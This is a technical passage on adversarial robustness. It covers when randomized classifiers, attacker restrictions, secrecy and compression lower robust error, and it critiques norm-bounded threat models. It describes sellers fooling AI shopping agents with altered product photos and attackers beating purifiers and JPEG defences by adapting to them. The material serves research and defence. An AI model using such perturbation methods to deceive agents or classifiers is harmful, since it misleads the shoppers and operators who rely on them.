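Randomizing can still help a defender who has only simple classifiers to choose from. In one example from the 2023 paper, no linear classifier has a robust error below one third, but choosing between two of them by a coin toss lowers it to one quarter. By the theorem, some deterministic classifier does at least as well as the coin toss, though it may not be linear. Randomizing therefore helps make up for having only simple classifiers, but it doesn't lower the minimum robust error across all classifiers.

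With three or more classes, randomizing the classifier can reduce the lowest achievable robust error. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally common inputs, each from its own class, arranged in a ring. The attacker can move any two neighbours to a shared point. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five inputs, because protecting one means giving up both its neighbours, so its robust error is at least 60%. A randomized classifier can reach 50% by choosing between the two possible labels with equal probability at each shared point. The researchers also constructed data for which the difference between the best deterministic and randomized classifiers approaches 50 percentage points.

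Randomizing can help only if there are conflicts between inputs of different classes. By the matching estimates, there are practically none among the CIFAR-10 training images at ℓ2 budgets up to 2.0, so randomizing would not help on those images.

Any gain from randomization also depends on the attacker having only one try. Lucas and colleagues pointed out that if a randomized classifier gets an attacked input right with probability p, it gets N independent tries all right with probability pᴺ. At p = 90%, it gets ten tries all right only about 35% of the time. In the ring, the randomized classifier is right half the time on one try but only a quarter of the time on two in a row, while the best deterministic classifier protects two inputs out of five however many times the attacker tries.

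### Restricting the attacker

Keeping the attacker away from part of the input shrinks the set of allowed changes, so it can lower the limit but never raise it. If an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reach only 100 of dataset B's 200 features, the other 100 keep their signal, and the limit falls from 50% to 2.3%.

With two equally common classes, hiding the classifier doesn't change the limit on robustness, so restricting queries can only make the training shortfall harder to exploit. On the line, one random probe near the input at 2 has a 17% chance of finding the faulty blue stretch, while ten probes have an 84% chance. Query limits also restrict how often an attacker can retry against a randomized classifier.

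Secrecy protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can develop an attack on a similar model. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* studies shopping agents built on a public model, which any seller can download and use to design a harmful product photo. Against attackers who knew the model but not the defence, a diffusion purifier kept the agent's accuracy at 85.0%. JPEG compression lost most of its apparent robustness once attackers knew about it, so the 85.0% doesn't measure how robust the purifier is against attackers who know about it.

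An attacker can weaken a defence without knowing exactly what it is, by preparing for a range of likely defences. In a test on photographs containing text, JPEG compression at quality 20 kept accuracy at 70.6% against changes designed to survive compression at qualities from 60 to 95. When the attacker also tried a change designed for qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 58.5%.

A defender also has an advantage when the attacker moves first. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) observed that an attack which doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from it and train on them. This advantage lasts until the attacker adapts. Other researchers defeated many proposed detectors of adversarial examples by adapting their attacks.

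Operators of spam filters have long played this repeated game. Gilmer and colleagues described spammers who draw an image from scratch around their advertisement, and defenders who respond with updated filters. They also wrote that operators of statistical malware detectors often assume a determined attacker can fool the detector. These operators therefore use it where attackers have little incentive to try, for example against known malware from unsophisticated groups, or to pass suspicious files to the right expert. A fallible classifier can also be useful if it relies on features that are hard for an attacker to change. These examples date from 2018, but they show that the effort an attack requires and the defender's ability to respond can provide protection without a robust classifier.

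### Who chooses the metric

An evaluator who halves the budget or switches to a more favourable norm lowers the calculated limit, but a real attacker doesn't have to respect either choice. This was the main criticism Gilmer and colleagues made of the field. In well over fifty papers on defences, the attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a small ℓp distance. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case.

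Some attackers face much looser constraints than a small change in ℓp norm. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A malware author can rewrite the whole program as long as it still does its damage. An attacker could knock over a stop sign or put a bag over it, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Shifting an image by one pixel is a large change in every ℓp norm for most images, though few people would notice it.

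In the recent shopping experiments, attackers could change each value in a product photo by up to 64/255, eight times the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Two annotators still classified the altered photos by product at least as accurately as the clean ones. A seller has no reason to stop at 8/255 if shoppers still recognize the product.

Robust error is an average over random inputs, but real attackers may also choose their starting point. The leading CIFAR-10 network has a robust error of at least 26.3%, so an attacker who needs only one success and can try ten random images will find a vulnerable one about 95% of the time. Even at a robust error of 1%, an attacker who can try a hundred images would find a vulnerable one 63% of the time.

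The usual reply is that tests that limit the size of changes with a norm are still a useful minimum. Gilmer and colleagues accepted the principle behind this reply, that a more powerful attacker can always imitate a weaker one, so a classifier that fails on tiny changes will also fail against anyone who can make those changes and others. The principle applies to the seller, who controls every pixel of the uploaded photo.

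A norm-bounded test is a sound minimum only where a real attacker could make all the changes it allows. Someone with a sticker can't adjust every pixel of a camera image by a chosen amount, and a malware author has to keep the program working. In such cases, a classifier might fail the test and still be safe in use, and training it to pass could do harm. In dataset A of the Gaussian model, for example, the best classifier for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 makes ten times as many errors on clean inputs as the best classifier for clean inputs. Gilmer and colleagues similarly doubted the value of a stop sign detector that resists tiny changes but misses ordinary signs more often.

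The table lists the interventions by what each one moves.

| Intervention | Robustness limit | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a source of information | lower or unchanged | helps little if the attacker can alter the new source freely |
| Merging classes | lower or unchanged | less informative answers |
| Refusing uncertain inputs | unchanged if refusals count as errors | fewer wrong answers, but the attacker can force refusals |
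| Compressing before the attack | can move either way | may lose information needed for clean accuracy |
| Compressing or denoising after the attack | unchanged | can reduce the shortfall or inflate the score |
| Randomizing, two classes | unchanged | can make up for overly simple classifiers; can inflate the score |
| Randomizing, three or more classes | can be lower for a single try | repeated tries can reverse the gain |
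| Blocking access to part of the input | lower or unchanged | none on clean accuracy |
| Secrecy and query limits, two classes | unchanged | make the shortfall harder to exploit |
| More training data | unchanged | can reduce the shortfall |
| A smaller budget in the test | lower or unchanged on paper | better score, same real attacker |
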